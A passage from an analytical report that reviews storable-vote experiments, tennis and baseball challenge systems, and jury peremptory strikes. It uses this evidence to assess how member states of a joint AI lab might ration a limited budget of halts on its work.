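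Her committee also knows how many meetings it will have, and its gains tend to grow with that number. She points out that members may want to renegotiate as the end approaches, and assumes that they are bound by what they agreed at the start. Sovereign states are harder to bind, and a state that had used its last halt would have an obvious reason to reopen the treaty.

### Who decides the order of business

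If votes are scarce, a chair who controls the agenda might try to make the other members use theirs up before the chair's favourite proposal comes to a vote. Casella (2011) tests this by letting the chair order a fixed list of proposals. All the members know the whole list and how much they care about each item, and the chair announces the order before anyone votes.

In one equilibrium with three members, two proposals and one bonus vote per member, the chair always puts its top priority first and uses its bonus vote there. Knowing this, the other members use their bonus votes on the first proposal only if they care at least one and a half times as much about it as about the second, which happens a third of the time. If the order revealed nothing about the chair's priorities, they would do so half the time. The chair gains because the others choose to use their bonus votes on the second proposal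 more often, without the chair having to trick them into wasting votes.

The chair's gain is small. With three proposals, the chair's expected score is 1 to 2% higher than the other members' in a committee of three, and 0.5 to 1% higher in a committee of four. In the committees she graphs, total welfare changes by at most about 0.2%. There is also always an equilibrium in which the order reveals nothing and the chair gains nothing. In her experiments, the chair's advantage was less than 1%.

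This is less reassuring for a joint lab, whose managers would decide what came up for review and when. The chair in the model can only reorder a list that everyone has already seen. Casella suspects that a chair who also picked the proposals would gain little more, but she leaves that case for future work. A lab's managers could split one training run into five review points, or attach a risky deployment to a release that every member wanted. Members would not know what was coming later in the year, so managers could also try to provoke them into using their halts on minor matters.

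The chair's signal would also work against it in a shared lab. Casella's chair benefits from revealing its top priority because the other members expect it to use its bonus vote there and mostly use theirs elsewhere. A lab member with a halt would not have to worry about being outvoted. Under the Forethought plan, the US would run the project from day to day, and if it revealed which training run mattered most to it, its partners would learn when a halt would give them the most leverage.

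## Laboratory and election tests of storable votes

Members of a real committee are unlikely to solve the equations behind storable votes, so economists have tested the rule on students to see whether people who play by instinct still save their votes for the decisions they care about most. They generally do, and they get most of the gains the theory predicts.

### Committees at Caltech and UCLA

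Casella and colleagues ran the main test, published in 2006, with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. The students voted by computer in committees of two, three or six, on two or three proposals in turn. For each proposal, the computer gave each student a value between −100 and 100, excluding 0, with every number equally likely. A student with a value of −80 earned 80 points if the proposal failed and nothing if it passed.

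Students saw their values one proposal at a time and never learned anyone else's. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. After each vote, the screen showed how many votes the other members had cast. Between rounds, the computer reshuffled the committees. Every session but one had 30 rounds. Students earned about $25 an hour.

Casella and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 100 means that every decision went to the side with the higher total value, and 0 means that a coin toss settled every decision that was not unanimous. On this scale, ordinary voting in a committee of two scores 0, although it achieves 90% of the best possible payoff.

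| Committee | Ordinary votes, predicted | Storable votes, two proposals, predicted | Storable votes, three proposals, predicted | Average gain from storable votes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | 0 | 37 | 52.6 | 38 |
| Three members | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 | 80.7 | −3 |
| Six members | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 4 |

The observed gains are averages over the sessions with two and three proposals. The prediction for three members and two proposals is a range because the game has several equilibria. In one of them, everybody always casts two votes, which is equivalent to ordinary voting.

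Across the thirteen sessions, the predicted scores account for 97.5% of the variation in the actual ones. That figure slightly overstates the theory's success, since all the two-member sessions had predicted scores below 60 and all the others had predicted scores above 80, so any theory that separated the two groups would fit well. Stronger evidence is that the students did worse with storable votes where the theory predicted they would. Three of the four sessions with three-member committees scored below ordinary voting, and no other session did. Casella and colleagues calculated the ordinary-voting scores from what the same students would have earned if each had cast one vote per proposal, rather than running separate sessions.

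### Why the wrong thresholds did little harm

Students cast more votes when their values were higher, but they did not switch to more votes at the theory's recommended thresholds. For the two-proposal sessions, Casella and colleagues calculated each student's error rate, the share of the student's choices that would have to change so that the number of votes never fell as the value rose. In every session, more than half the students had error rates below 10%. In all, 95 of 99 students had error rates below 40%, compared with 2 of 21 simulated voters who chose at random.

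The simplest case is a committee of two with two proposals. A student should cast both bonus votes on the first proposal if its value is above 50 and neither if it is below, whatever the other member does. Instead, the typical student cast one bonus vote when the value reached about 37 and both when it reached about 62. Practice made little difference, as the median thresholds were 33 and 61 in the first ten rounds and 36 and 63 in the rest.

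Thresholds also barely changed with the size of the committee. With six members, the equilibrium thresholds are 45 and 55, but the median students used about 31 and 65. Although these look like a rule of thumb that splits the range of values into thirds, a model in which students make mistakes, but less often make mistakes that would lose them more, fits the choices better in six of the seven two-proposal sessions.

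The wrong thresholds lost students so few points because payoffs hardly change near the best ones. In the two-member, two-proposal game, more than half the students used thresholds that would lose them less than 7.5 of the 37 available points against an opponent who played perfectly. Splitting bonus votes also helps the other member. If both members divided the range into thirds, they would score 44, more than in equilibrium. To check that payoffs depended on behaviour, Casella and colleagues simulated students who chose their votes at random, and these earned less in every treatment.

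In the four-review model of a single halt, a member similarly loses little by using imprecise thresholds. A member that uses the best thresholds gains 0.742 a year. It would gain 0.719 if it used a threshold of 0.5 at each of the first three reviews and then used any remaining halt in October, and 0.717 if the threshold were 0.75. A member that always halted in January would gain only 0.5. A member would therefore not need to calculate the best thresholds to use its halts well, provided that it halted more readily when it cared more.

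A later experiment with a different currency found the same tolerance for mistakes. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited people online and repeatedly paired them at random to bid for a resource with points called karma. How urgently each person needed the resource changed over time. Almost everybody did at least as well with bidding as with random allocation. People did best when their bids were on average within one point of the theoretical optimum, but they still gained when they were three or four points out. Random allocation is easier to beat than majority voting, so the result is stronger evidence that such budgets tolerate mistakes than that they outperform ordinary rules.

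### Did the students hoard their votes?

In the two-proposal sessions, the median thresholds imply that a typical student spent an average of 0.9 to 1.05 of the two bonus votes on the first proposal. Equilibrium play calls for about one, so students used their votes at about the right speed, though they split them more often than they should have.

With three proposals, students held back more bonus votes than they should have in theory. In committees of two, they too often cast none on the first proposal. In committees of six, they should have cast all three on the first proposal whenever their value was above 76, about a quarter of the time, but they rarely did. This probably did the committees no harm, because the rule that maximises a six-person committee's joint payoff would never have anyone cast all three bonus votes on the first proposal.

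Casella and colleagues also ran a session to isolate the value of waiting. They gave 20 students three bonus votes but only two proposals, in committees of two. These students were much more willing to cast two or three bonus votes at the first opportunity than students with the same number of votes and three proposals. People thus saved more votes when more decisions lay ahead, as a member with a veto budget should early in the year.

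The experiments cannot show whether members of a joint lab would rush to use up their halts at the end. A member could let its last halt expire, but the students had no such choice, because all their leftover votes went to the last proposal, however little they cared about it.

Casella and colleagues analysed the second proposal in the three-proposal sessions only for committees of two, in an appendix to their 2003 working paper. They left out larger committees because the right choice on that proposal depends on how many votes every member has left, and six members can have 4,096 different combinations. The sessions could have shown how people in larger committees treat an opponent who has run out of votes, since the screen displayed what everyone had spent. This matters to a joint lab because its managers could schedule a risky training run just after the most worried member has used its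 last halt.

### Minorities that would otherwise always lose

In those committees, each student was as likely to be for a proposal as against it, so nobody lost every time. A small member of a joint lab might face a majority that disagrees with it on almost everything. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman studied this situation with 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2005). Two students always opposed the other three, except in one session where four opposed five, so the minority would never have won under ordinary voting. Each committee voted on two proposals, and each student had two bonus votes.

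Storable votes let a minority win by concentrating its votes. If two minority students use all their votes on the first proposal, they cast six between them. The three majority students can cast nine if they do the same, but only three if they save their bonus votes. The minority therefore tends to win when it cares a lot about a proposal and the majority does not.

In some sessions, members of each side had independent values, so they could disagree about which proposal mattered more. In others, everyone on the same side had the same value.

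| | Independent values, three against two | Independent values, five against four | Shared values, three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions won by the minority, predicted | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| Decisions won by the minority, observed | about 15% | about 23% | 20–25% |
| Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's, predicted | 26% | 36% | 38.5% |
| Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's, observed | 16–20% | 30% | 33–45% |

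The payoffs show whether the minority won the decisions it cared about. A side that won 15% of decisions at random would earn about 18% as much per member as the other side. With independent values, minorities earned about what they would have if their wins had been random. With shared values, they earned clearly more, so minorities directed their votes well only when their members agreed on which decisions mattered.

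Total payoffs were a little worse than predicted. With independent values, storable votes lowered the committee's total by almost 10 points on the same 100-point scale, against a predicted loss of 4. With shared values they raised it by 2 points, against a predicted gain of 7. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) concluded that total payoffs either fall little or rise, which is a fair summary of the results with shared values but generous for those with independent values.

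Minority students also had more to lose from mistakes. With independent values, a minority student who always split the bonus votes would lose nearly 15% of the expected payoff, compared with less than 4% for a majority student. Majority students split their votes more often, perhaps because they had less to lose.

Some groups with shared values could exchange anonymous messages before voting, and in others one student cast all of a side's votes. Minority groups that could exchange messages spent their votes consistently, but neither arrangement improved total payoffs. A large part of the shortfall came from one UCLA session in which many students chose almost at random.

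In the experiments, a minority with divided priorities mostly wasted its extra power, which limited what it could impose on the majority. But a state with a veto budget would not need to coordinate with anyone, so it could halt the lab's work over a concern that none of its allies shared.

### One bonus vote in a student election

The experimenters chose the values in all of these sessions. For *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010) instead asked voters for their own values. In the spring of 2006, after students at two Columbia University schools had voted in their annual elections, the researchers asked them to rate the importance of each two-candidate contest from 1 to 10 and to say where they would have cast one extra vote. They received 276 usable answers from the School of General Studies, which had three such contests, and 502 from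 Columbia College, which had four.

The bonus vote was hypothetical, because the university did not let the researchers change the real voting rules. It would not have changed any result among the students who answered. In one contest at Columbia College, for example, a candidate led by 230 votes to 195, but the trailing candidate's supporters rated the contest 6.1 on average, compared with 4.9 for the leader's. The trailing candidate would have received 38 bonus votes to the leader's 30, too few to close the 35-vote gap.

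To estimate how often the bonus vote might matter, the researchers simulated 10,000 elections for each school by drawing voters at random from their respondents, with repeats allowed. They tried four rules for casting the bonus vote. At Columbia College, the minority won at least one contest in 11% of the simulated elections if students voted as they had said they would. The other three rules, based on a statistical model of the answers or on the students' ratings, gave 15%, 23% and 29%. The researchers' headline estimate is that a minority with intense preferences has a 15 to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, which fits these three rules better than the students' stated choices.

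When a minority won at the college, the total of the students' ratings for the winning candidates rose in 86 to 96% of cases, depending on the rule. At General Studies, both sides felt about equally strongly in the close contests. The minority won at least one contest in 14 to 16% of simulations, but its wins raised the total much less reliably. Under the students' own choices, minority wins lowered the total slightly on average.

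Most students, 89% at General Studies and 81% at the college, said they would use the bonus vote on a contest to which they gave their highest rating. But the researchers fitted a simple model to the choices and estimated that about a third of students were simply picking the most prominent contest. Almost nobody seemed to choose the closest contest, where an extra vote would have been most likely to matter. The students knew little about the likely results, and about half of those who predicted the General Studies presidential race named the wrong winner. A state's delegation would be better informed, but it too might be tempted to halt a model release that was in the headlines instead of an obscure training run that worried its experts.

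The election data do not show how people save votes over time, because students considered all the contests at once. The respondents were also volunteers, and only 24% of those who voted at the college and 58% at General Studies gave usable answers.

### Assigned values and hidden motives

In the laboratory, a value of 80 meant only 80 points. No student had a private reason for voting that differed from the official one, and nobody had to explain a vote. The students' habit of using more votes when they cared more would look the same whether 80 stood for a dangerous model or for the benefit of delaying a rival. This habit therefore fits the theory's prediction that states would save halts for the moments they valued most, whether or not those moments were dangerous.

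The experiment also lacked some pressures that might restrain a state. The computer reshuffled the committees after every round, so students could not build a reputation or retaliate. A lab member would have to defend each halt to partners it would meet again, which might discourage self-serving halts or might only lead members to justify them better.

The stakes were also small. A poor choice cost a student very little money, while a state that used its last halt too early could be unable to stop a catastrophe. Higher stakes might make states calculate more carefully than students did, but might also make them hold on to their last halt for too long, since students already held back too much with only three decisions to make.

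An experiment closer to a veto budget would give each participant two numbers for every decision, one for a danger that would hurt everyone and one for a private gain from delay that only that participant could see. Participants would have to cite the danger whenever they called a halt. Researchers could run the game with and without a cap on halts and compare how closely the halts followed each number. If halts followed the private gain more closely under the cap, participants would be saving them for the times when delay benefited them most.

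## Limited challenges in tennis and baseball

Professional tennis players and baseball teams also have to decide when to use a scarce right, with far more at stake than the students in the voting experiments. In both sports, players may contest an official's decision only a limited number of times, and ball-tracking cameras settle each dispute within seconds. The records therefore show who challenged, how many challenges they had left, how much the decision mattered and whether they were right. Baseball's records also cover the decisions that nobody contested. Few courts or governments that ration a right keep records this complete.

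### When tennis players dispute a line call

In 2006 the main professional tennis tournaments began to let players challenge the umpire's calls using Hawk-Eye, a system that uses high-speed cameras to work out where the ball landed. At most of these tournaments, a player started each set with two challenges and got one more for a tiebreak, the deciding game of a level set. If Hawk-Eye overturned the call, the player won the point and kept the challenge. Otherwise the score stood and the player lost the challenge.

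Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, collected umpires' records of 2,784 challenges from 35 men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. Players challenged 2.6% of points. Of the 2,008 challenges with enough detail for the main analysis, 38% succeeded.

Abramitzky and colleagues measure the value of a point and of a challenge by how much each changes a player's chance of winning the match. A successful challenge raises that chance because he gains the point. A failed one lowers it slightly because he may need that challenge later in the set. He should challenge if the probability of success times the value of the point is greater than the probability of failure times the value of the lost challenge. They calculate both values by working backwards from the end of the match, as in the four-review model.

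Losing a challenge usually does a player little harm, because only about 2% of points end in a call close enough to dispute. At the average challenged point, about 28 points remain in the set, so a player who loses his last challenge has a 45% chance of later facing a close call that he cannot contest. With six points left, the chance is 12%.

The umpires recorded only the points that players challenged, so nobody can calculate directly how often players let a close call go. Abramitzky and colleagues infer it from the success rate of challenges. Players who challenge only when nearly certain succeed more often than those who challenge on a hunch, so if success rates are lower in some situation, players must have needed less confidence to challenge there. This inference assumes that close calls are equally common and equally hard to judge throughout a match.

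| Comparison | Success rate with less at stake | Success rate with more at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Score within a game | 56.4% (one player leads 40–0) | 33.3% (level at 40–40) |
| Stage of the set | 40.5% (early) | 34.9% (late) |
| Kind of game | 38.7% (ordinary) | 26.5% (tiebreak) |

Players challenged on weaker evidence when more was at stake. The score within a game gives the cleanest comparison, although it includes only 55 challenges at 40–0. Late in a set and in tiebreaks, players also have fewer points left to save a challenge for, which would lower their success rates even if the stakes were the same. Regressions that separate the two effects found that success rates were lower on important points, and 5 to 15 percentage points higher when a player had one challenge left than when he had two.

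Players' challenges raised their chance of winning a match by about 1.55 percentage points, which is 97% of the gain from the best strategy. Players who challenged just as often but picked close calls at random would have achieved 75% of that gain. The 97% figure depends partly on how often players would succeed if they challenged every close call. Abramitzky and colleagues estimated this rate from only 37 challenges, 11 of them successful, by players who had no reason to save a challenge for later. Other plausible assumptions give results from 89% to almost 100%.

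Players got close to the optimum partly because even challenging every close call until they ran out would have worked quite well. A lab member with one halt a year would have less room for error, since always using it at the first review achieved only two-thirds of the best score in the four-review model.

### Too few challenges

The players' main mistake was challenging too rarely. In the 741 matches with at least one challenge, the two players together averaged about 2.3 failed challenges. The rules allowed them at least eight, since even the shortest match has two sets and each player could fail twice per set. At one Australian Open, where the limit was three failures per set, men made fewer than 1.5 challenges each per set and about a third succeeded, according to Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?*.

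Players also differed widely in how often they challenged. In George Mather's study of line calls, one top-ten player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments, while another made 52 (University of Sussex, 2008). Mather concluded that umpires will always make some errors, so players should use all the challenges they have.

Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that players disliked being publicly wrong. The allowance of challenges resets with each set, so the best strategy is the same in the third set as in the first. Players still seemed to challenge more readily in later sets, although the difference could be due to chance. Players who were winning were also right more often when they challenged, which suggests that they challenged only the clearer errors. An equal dislike of embarrassment throughout the match would explain both patterns, since it matters most when little is at stake. Commentators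 mock bad challenges, and one recalled the crowd laughing when Marat Safin disputed a serve that had landed almost 40 cm inside the line.

A state that halted a shared AI lab over a false alarm would also face criticism. In the four-review model, a small penalty of this kind mainly deterred trivial halts, but the tennis evidence suggests that people can mind it enough to skip worthwhile challenges too.

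### The baseball rule

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate that depends on the batter's height. If it did, the pitch is a strike, and otherwise it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Each team bats once per inning, until it has three outs, and a game normally lasts nine innings.

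In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike challenge system. Each team starts a game with two challenges, which its batters, catchers and pitchers share. A team keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails. A team that has run out gets one more for each extra inning. The league could have let the cameras call every pitch, but *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports little support for that. In a 2024 survey it describes, 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% preferred full automation.

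Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, adapted the tennis reasoning to baseball and measured the stakes in runs instead of chances of winning. Let q be the probability that a challenge will succeed, G the runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and L the runs the team can expect to lose later because it has one challenge fewer. A player should challenge if

qG > (1 − q)L,

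which is the same as requiring q to exceed L/(G + L).

Two calls from the 2026 season show how much the required confidence can vary. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals was batting in the first inning with two outs, two runners on base, three balls and two strikes. The umpire called the next pitch a strike, ending the inning, and Marte did not challenge. Tracking data put the ball about 2.4 inches outside the zone. A successful challenge would have let Marte walk to first base and kept the inning going, which was worth 0.782 runs on average. Losing a challenge would have reduced the Royals' expected runs by 0.090. Marte therefore needed to be only 0.090/(0.782 + 0.090), or 10.3%, confident that the umpire was wrong for a challenge to be worthwhile.

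His confidence is unknown, but the model estimates that a batter who judged the pitch's location correctly, and knew his eye was unreliable, would have put his chance of a successful challenge at 39%. The expected gain from challenging was then 0.39 × 0.782, or about 0.31 runs, and the expected loss was 0.61 × 0.090, or about 0.05 runs.

Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds also faced a called strike in the first inning with two outs, but it was the first pitch to him and nobody was on base. Overturning the call would gain only 0.032 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost 0.085, so he needed to be at least 72.6% sure. He challenged and won. Under the model, a batter would have been that sure about the pitch less than 1% of the time, so the challenge was probably a poor risk.

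A failed challenge hurts a team more when it is the team's last. In the first inning with no outs, a home batter who would gain 0.10 runs from a successful challenge needs to be 47% sure of winning it if his team has two challenges left and 61% sure if it has one. These figures imply that losing one of two challenges sets the team back about 0.09 runs, and losing the last one about 0.16. Both losses shrink as the game goes on.

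Pipping-Gamón and colleagues developed the rule on 1,442 games from the first half of the season and tested it on 983 later games. For each call that went against a team, they estimated whether a player following the rule would have challenged it.

| Per game | What teams did | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs recovered, both teams | 0.452 | 0.536 |
| Challenges, both teams | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Success rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
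| Runs per successful challenge | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Failed challenges per team | 1.04 | 1.73 |

The rule recovers 18.5% more runs because it leads to more challenges and more valuable ones, even though more of them fail. The gain is about one run every twelve games, shared between two teams, and assumes that players follow the rule exactly. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues also left the recorded pitches unchanged, although overturning a call would have changed what happened next.

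By this measure, baseball teams achieved 84% of what was possible under the rule, compared with 97% in tennis. The gap does not prove that tennis players ration challenges better, because baseball players were in their first season with the system and the two estimates use different models and units.

The test also shows why a high success rate can be a bad sign. The Los Angeles Dodgers' Andy Pages won 11 of his 25 regular-season challenges (44%). After he failed again in the playoffs, his manager barred him from challenging, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). Yet the better rule would also produce a 44% success rate across all players. Pages may have chosen his moments badly, but the percentage can't prove it. Similarly, members of a joint AI lab who judged each other by how often a halt uncovered a real danger would encourage everyone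 to wait until a danger was nearly certain.

### Wrong calls that nobody challenged

Over the whole regular season, teams made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. These totals can't show whether players were cautious, because they leave out the calls that players could have challenged and didn't. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the league's own statistics page, therefore reports both an overturn rate, which is the share of challenges that succeed, and a challenge rate, which is the share of calls against a team that the team contests while it still has a challenge.

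*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the 8,447 challenges that players made up to 24 August, 53.6% of which succeeded. Its analysis of challenge rates counts 146,725 opportunities, of which players used 7,381, or 5%. Most of the other calls were correct, so players were right not to challenge them.

A better measure of caution is how often players challenged clearly wrong calls. When the umpire had missed by one to three inches, batters challenged roughly 19 to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31 to 65%, and larger errors generally drew more challenges. Many calls that the cameras would have reversed therefore stood, even though the team had a challenge available.

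Some of these players didn't know that the call was wrong. Lee and colleagues estimated each call's chance of reversal in two ways, once from the exact position of the pitch and once from information available to a player at the time. Challenge rates differed by about 21 percentage points between calls with low and high chances of reversal when the estimate used the players' information, but by only about 6 points when it used the exact position. Players thus responded to what they could see, which was often a poor guide. But they also left many calls unchallenged when the visible evidence favoured them, so limited information doesn't fully explain why they didn't challenge.

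The figures from Pipping-Gamón and colleagues give a rough idea of how many runs teams lose to each problem. A team that knew the exact location of every pitch would never lose a challenge, and two such teams would recover 1.347 runs a game between them. Real teams recovered 0.452. Following the rule would close only about 9% of the gap. The rest arises because players can't judge pitches exactly, or don't act consistently on their judgement, and they lose a challenge each time they contest a correct call. If challenges were unlimited, they could contest every call that went against them.

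The cap therefore hurts unsure people most. Catchers, who watch from directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49%. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that batters recovered about a quarter of the runs available to them and the fielding side about 40%. In Baseball Savant's *ABS Challenges*, the average catcher also took 40% of the runs available to him, and one of the best took 53%. Equal veto budgets at a lab would probably similarly favour members with strong technical teams, since they could more often tell a real danger from a false alarm.

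### Holding back early and spending late

The season totals by inning suggest that teams saved challenges for later. They made 1,366 in the ninth inning, more than in any other, and won 40% of them. In the first three innings they averaged 1,005 per inning and won 61%, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *“Trọng tài robot” đảo ngược 54% quyết định bị khiếu nại*. The challenge rate probably rose more than the count did, because some teams have no challenges left by the ninth inning and the home team doesn't bat in it if it is already ahead.

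Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* further divides the challenges by how many the team had left. These figures cover 4,452 challenges and run only to mid-June.

| Innings | Challenges with two left | Success rate | Challenges with one left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1,110 | 59% | 106 | 58% |
| 4–6 | 1,114 | 54% | 327 | 58% |
| 7–9 | 988 | 46% | 723 | 51% |

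As the game went on, players challenged on weaker evidence. In the ninth inning, teams that still had both challenges won only 36% of their challenges, while teams with one left won 46%. This fits option value, because a team with two challenges in the last inning has almost no reason to save them. The difference disappears over the whole game, where both groups won 53%, because teams are more often down to one challenge late in the game, when success rates are lower anyway.

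Teams still conserved their last challenge only modestly. Lee and colleagues found that, for calls with similar chances of a successful challenge, teams with one challenge left contested them about as often as teams with two, except when success already looked likely. Under the rule, though, a first-inning batter should need noticeably more confidence to challenge when his team has one left than when it has two.

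Unlike the students in the voting experiments, a baseball team can let its leftover challenges expire. Many do, but teams also use them on doubtful calls late in the game, as the four-review model predicts members will do with leftover halts.

Stakes are often higher in late innings, which could also explain the decline in success rates. The count of balls and strikes gives a cleaner test of stakes because it resets with every batter. On the first pitch to a batter, a call changes little, and players won 59% of 967 challenges. With three balls and two strikes, the call on a pitch the batter doesn't swing at ends his turn, and players won 38% of 410 challenges. Lee and colleagues found that umpires call a wider zone in some counts than in others, but both of these counts are in the middle of that range, so umpires' habits probably don't explain the gap. As in tennis, players seem to have challenged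 on weaker evidence when the call mattered more.

The pattern is less clear when situations are grouped by leverage index, which measures how much a moment could swing the game and averages 1. Success rates were 51% in the least important situations and 57%, 52% and 57% in the next three groups. They fell below 50% only in the most important situations, to 46.5%. More than half of all challenges came in situations of below-average importance, but this proves little without knowing how many pitches were thrown in them. The evidence for saving challenges for big moments is therefore clear for decisive pitches but weak for play in general.

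Teams' unused challenges suggest that they were too cautious. Over the season, each team lost about one challenge per game out of a possible two, but would have lost about 1.7 by following the rule. Teams did grow bolder, making 4.19 challenges a game in the first half of the season and 4.59 in the second. Their success rate also rose slightly, from about 53% to about 55%. It should have fallen if they had only become less selective, so they were probably also getting better at judging pitches.

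Some players also held off on challenging until later games, even though the allowance resets every game and they saved nothing by waiting. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without making a challenge and said he would consider it in the World Series, the championship final. Making a whole game more important multiplies G and L by the same factor, so the required confidence stays the same.

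Teams nevertheless challenged more in the playoffs than in the regular season, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Batters' challenges also succeeded more often, so better players or closer attention may be part of the reason. But players who are reluctant to look foolish over something minor would also challenge more when more is at stake, which would explain why tennis players seemed bolder in the third set.

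### Refunds, quick verdicts and honest motives

A team keeps its challenge when it succeeds, so the starting allowance limits only failed challenges. By mid-June, teams had made three or more challenges in 33% of their games, including a few that went to extra innings, and none in 9%. On three occasions, a team had made nine in a single game. Under a plain veto budget, a member that halted the lab would use up a veto even if the danger was real.

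This difference matters most when the gain is small. Without a refund, a player loses L whether he is right or wrong, so he should challenge only if qG > L. If L stayed the same, Marte's required confidence would rise only from 10.3% to 11.5%. But the batter with 0.10 runs to gain and two challenges left would need to be about 89% sure instead of 47%, and with one challenge left he should never challenge. A plain cap would therefore probably discourage halts over moderate dangers more strongly than the evidence from sport suggests.

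Refunding successful challenges also requires a way to decide who was right. Hawk-Eye's average error in tennis was 3.6 mm, and players had to accept its call. No instrument can measure whether an AI model was dangerous enough to justify a halt, and if the halt led the lab to change the model, members might never find out what the original would have done.

Abramitzky and colleagues attribute tennis players' good decisions partly to frequent practice and immediate feedback, and they urge extreme caution in applying the result elsewhere. They contrast the players with American football coaches, who in one study often made poor choices about when to give up the ball, perhaps because their jobs depended on how team owners saw them. A delegate to a joint lab may be more like the coaches, because the delegate would call few halts, learn slowly whether they were right and answer to a government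 at home.

Players also have little reason to challenge a call that they know is right. They might hope for a mistake by the machine, or want a rest or a break in the opponent's momentum, but a tennis challenge takes only 20 to 30 seconds. If many players had challenged for these reasons, the records would contain many hopeless challenges, but 92% concerned balls that landed within 100 mm of the line. This is encouraging only where the delay is short and a player who makes a false claim loses a challenge.

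A halt that delayed a rival's announcement by two weeks would be worth far more than a short rest. The baseball rule can include this motive by adding S, what a member gains from the delay itself, whether or not the danger is real. Even with refunds and a perfect judge, the member should then halt if qG + S > (1 − q)L. For the batter who needed to be 47% sure, a gain of 0.05 from delay would lower the requirement to about 20%. If S were greater than L, a member would halt with no evidence of danger.

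## How lawyers spend a fixed number of jury strikes

A peremptory challenge resembles a halt under a plain veto budget more closely than a tennis player's challenge to a line call does. A lawyer who strikes a juror never learns how that juror would have voted and loses the strike either way, whereas a tennis player learns within seconds whether he was right and keeps the challenge if he was.

The court summons a pool of people for jury selection. The judge excuses those who can't serve, for example because of illness or a language barrier. The judge or the lawyers then question the rest about their backgrounds and opinions. After the judge rules on any challenges for cause, the lawyers use their strikes. In US federal courts, the number of strikes depends on the type of case.

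| Federal case | Strikes for the prosecution or plaintiff | Strikes for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Crime for which the government seeks the death penalty | 20 | 20 |
| Other felony | 6 | 10 |
| Misdemeanour | 3 | 3 |
| Civil case | 3 | 3 |

State rules vary more. *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* (Ford 2010) found that defendants got between one and 25 strikes, and almost every state allowed more for more serious crimes. Forty states always gave both sides the same number, and none gave the defendant fewer than the prosecution. For felonies without a possible death sentence, the median is six strikes a side (Halper and Kashner 2024, *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*).

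Judges often grant more strikes than these caps allow. In one case that Ford cites, the prosecution used 73 strikes and the defence used 72. Lawyers rarely object to a larger allowance, since it gives them more influence over the jury. Members of a joint lab would have more reason to object, because each would suffer some of the harm from the others' extra halts.

### One juror at a time or from a full list

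Most US courts seat enough people to fill the jury. The lawyers question them and strike some, and others from the pool replace them. This continues until the lawyers have accepted a full jury or run out of strikes. Other courts question everyone first, then give the lawyers a list long enough to fill the jury even if both sides use all their strikes. With 12 seats and ten strikes a side, the list needs 32 names.

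A lawyer who sees the full list of potential jurors has no reason to save strikes and does best by removing the ten least favourable people. A lawyer who sees one group at a time has to guess who will come next. Ford repeats a story about a North Carolina lawyer in a malpractice case against a cardiologist. The lawyer struck a nurse, and a doctor's husband took her place. He struck the husband, and a cardiology student took his. By then he had no strikes left and wanted the nurse back.

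Lawyers sometimes know the order in which jurors will be called. Huey (2024), in *Institutional Design of Criminal Justice Processes*, quotes trial consultants who tell lawyers to ask for the order of the juror list, because the worst jurors may be at the end and it may be best to save strikes for them. This plan can fail if the order changes. In a Maryland case that Ford describes, one seat remained, and the defence had three strikes left while the prosecution had none. The clerk had been calling people in list order, so the defence struck the next three to reach the fourth, whom it liked best. The clerk then skipped three names and called the seventh. If a member of a joint lab saved its halts for a particular training run, the managers could defeat its plan by moving the run.

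### When to strike a juror

Statisticians began to model these choices in the 1970s, after defence teams in political trials had started using opinion surveys to decide whom to strike. Some people feared that prosecutors with bigger budgets would do the same. In *Optimal Peremptory Challenges in Trials by Juries*, Roth, Kadane and DeGroot (1976) asked how each side would use such information.

In this model, jurors come up one at a time. After questioning, each lawyer estimates the probability that the juror will vote to convict, and knows the other's estimate. Each lawyer must accept or strike the juror before seeing the next one. The prosecutor wants to maximise the probability that every juror votes to convict, and the defence wants to minimise it. The number of decisions is limited, so the lawyers can find their best strategies by working backwards from the last decision, as with halts.

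*Optimal Jury Selection* (Brams and Davis, 1978) works out when each lawyer should strike a juror, assuming both sides agree on how likely each juror is to convict. The prosecutor strikes anyone below a lower cut-off, the defence strikes anyone above a higher one, and both accept the people in between. The cut-offs change during selection, depending on how many seats remain and how many strikes each side has left.

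The smallest example has one seat to fill and one strike a side, and each potential juror's probability of convicting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither side had a strike, the first person would take the seat and the average probability of conviction would be 1/2. If only the prosecutor had a strike, he would use it on anyone below 1/2, which would raise the average to 5/8. If only the defence had one, the average would be 3/8. When both sides have a strike, a prosecutor who strikes the first juror leaves only the defence with a strike, so the average becomes 3/8. He should therefore strike only a juror below 3/8, and by the same reasoning the defence should strike only a juror above 5/8.

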